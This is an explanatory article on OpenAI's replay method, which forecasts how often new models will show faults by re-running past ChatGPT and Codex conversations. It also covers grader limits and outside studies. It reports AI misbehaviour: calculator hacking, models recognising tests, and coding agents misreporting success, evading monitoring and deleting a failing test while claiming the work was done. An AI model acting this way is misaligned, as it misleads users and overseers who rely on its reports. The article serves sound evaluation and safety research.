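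Replay had a smaller error than the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates had changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. This split favours replay, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold for every fault in the first group. A developer also can't know before release which faults belong in that group. The comparison with difficult prompts is fairer. OpenAI could derive a forecast from the difficult prompts for 9 faults, and replay forecast the rate better on 6 of them, including all 4 whose rates had changed a lot.

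### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the conversations differ from those the new model will have, or because the software that generates the replies differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write F for the original forecast, S for the rate in this second replay, and A for the actual rate. Then

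F/A = (F/S) × (S/A).

F and S come from the same model and the same replay software, so F/S measures the effect of using the older model's conversations. S and A come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so S/A measures the effect of the replay environment. If F is 10, S is 20 and A is 50, the old conversations lower the forecast by a factor of 2 and the replay environment lowers it by another factor of 2.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 5. If the two errors were in opposite directions, they would partly cancel.

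The largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. As with the file format in the Toronto kidney trial, a technical mismatch caused more error than a change in the cases.

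The 2.5-fold figure applies to two successive versions of one product, released months apart. A new feature could bring in conversations unlike any in the sample, and then the old conversations might become the main source of error. Even with the same model, rates varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues had sampled from a long period and now think that the most recent conversations might have been a better choice. (OpenAI also changed the product's built-in instructions during these periods, so the weekly variation did not come from users alone.)

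### Whether a replay looks like a test

To find out whether a model can recognise replay as a test, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also had monitors read the model's written reasoning for thoughts that someone might be overseeing or grading it.

| Source of the transcript | GPT-5.2 judged it a test | Reasoning about oversight |
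|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Six groups of standard tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised the standard tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.

This is the strongest result in the study, because the gap is very large and appears in every group of tests, from mathematics problems to tests for scheming. GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be about as test-like as real use. A newer model might detect details that GPT-5.2 missed, so developers need to repeat the check for each model. The result also doesn't show that recognizing tests caused any of the errors in the difficult-prompts forecasts, since those prompts also came from real users.

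### Replaying the work of coding agents

Conversations are harder to replay when the model also takes actions. A coding agent may have run hundreds of commands that depended on files and websites which have since changed. Letting an unreleased model run commands on live systems could cause the harm that developers want to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each command. This model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only versions of network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge built on GPT-5.4 then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of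 it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A better judge might still tell simulated runs from real ones, and the original run helps the simulation less when the new model approaches the task differently. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, most faults occurred about as often as in real use, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works.

### Using public conversations

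Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free use of older models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

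Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors were about 37 times larger for six faults in agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had scores for 11 of these models from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). The judge was an OpenAI model, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with a second judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model and could have had the same bias.

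### What a shared grader can't reveal

The main study has the problem of shared errors described earlier, because the same AI grader scores the replayed replies and the real ones. Suppose 100 replies in 100,000 contain a certain fault, and the grader catches half of them and wrongly flags 20 others. If the replay is perfect, the grader reports a rate of 70 per 100,000 both before and after release, so the forecast looks accurate even though the true rate is 100 per 100,000.

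Such errors can also hide a change. If the true rate doubles to 200, the same grader reports 120, an increase of only 1.7-fold.

OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, for use in its published safety reports. Rechecking them for each new model would require people to label some replies, including ones the grader did not flag. In this example, 1,000 unflagged replies would contain an average of 0.5 missed cases, so reviewers would need a weighted sample like those described earlier.

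Graders also need to read the model's reasoning to identify some faults. For example, a statement counts as fabricated only if it contradicts what the model wrote while thinking. When graders could read the reasoning for the real conversations but not the replayed ones, the average forecast error for deception faults in WildChat rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. If a new model's reasoning is harder to follow, graders may miss faults both before and after release, and the forecasts could still look accurate. Transformer reports that reasoning is much harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models.

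### Other limits of the design

Most replays cover a single reply. The new model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from the old one, and the user never responds, so faults that build up over a long exchange may not appear. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that may not hold for agents that work for hours. In an account of problems with its long-running models, OpenAI argues that tests should match real tasks in length as well as variety.

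Replaying conversations can also miss rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke severe failures.

There have been few chances to test the audit for unknown faults. When Williams and colleagues ran it on a replay of GPT-5.1's release, it found calculator hacking, the only new fault they know of in ChatGPT over that period. This is encouraging, but it is only one fault, which was fairly common and which they already knew about.

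The sample also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who don't let OpenAI use their data. Someone who plans to misuse a model might well choose a temporary chat. The rates measured after release come from the same restricted traffic, so comparing them with the forecasts can't show whether the forecasts apply to the excluded traffic.

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the two weeks of real use they would be judged against had ended. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the published forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. However, they are not quite the forecasts that OpenAI had when it released the model.

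The changes affected the result of the comparison with difficult prompts. The forecasts from before release gave a result that could easily have been chance (p = 0.13), while the new forecasts gave one that looked strong (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected mistakes in the comparison forecasts, which raised the final p-value to 0.047. They say that nobody should treat this as confirmation. Correcting a mistyped rate for fabricated facts also made their method look worse.

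### Independent evidence and later use

All the authors worked at OpenAI, studied its models and used its private data. They were open about unfavourable results, which makes the study more credible, but it would gain much more credibility if another company repeated it on its own models. No company seems to have published such a replication yet.

The closest outside evidence comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. It measured the agents' behavior but didn't forecast it. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions, and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't get to work. These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which count single replies in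 ChatGPT. But outside measurements like these could be used to check a developer's forecasts if the developer and the outside researchers agreed on the definitions.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Before deploying coding agents built on GPT-5.5 internally, it predicted more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports forecasts from a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which OpenAI found about half as many of the more serious faults with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about how the two models handle the same work, but some of the difference could arise because Astra's reasoning is harder for a grader to read. Having people review a sample of both models' actions, without the reasoning, would help show how much.
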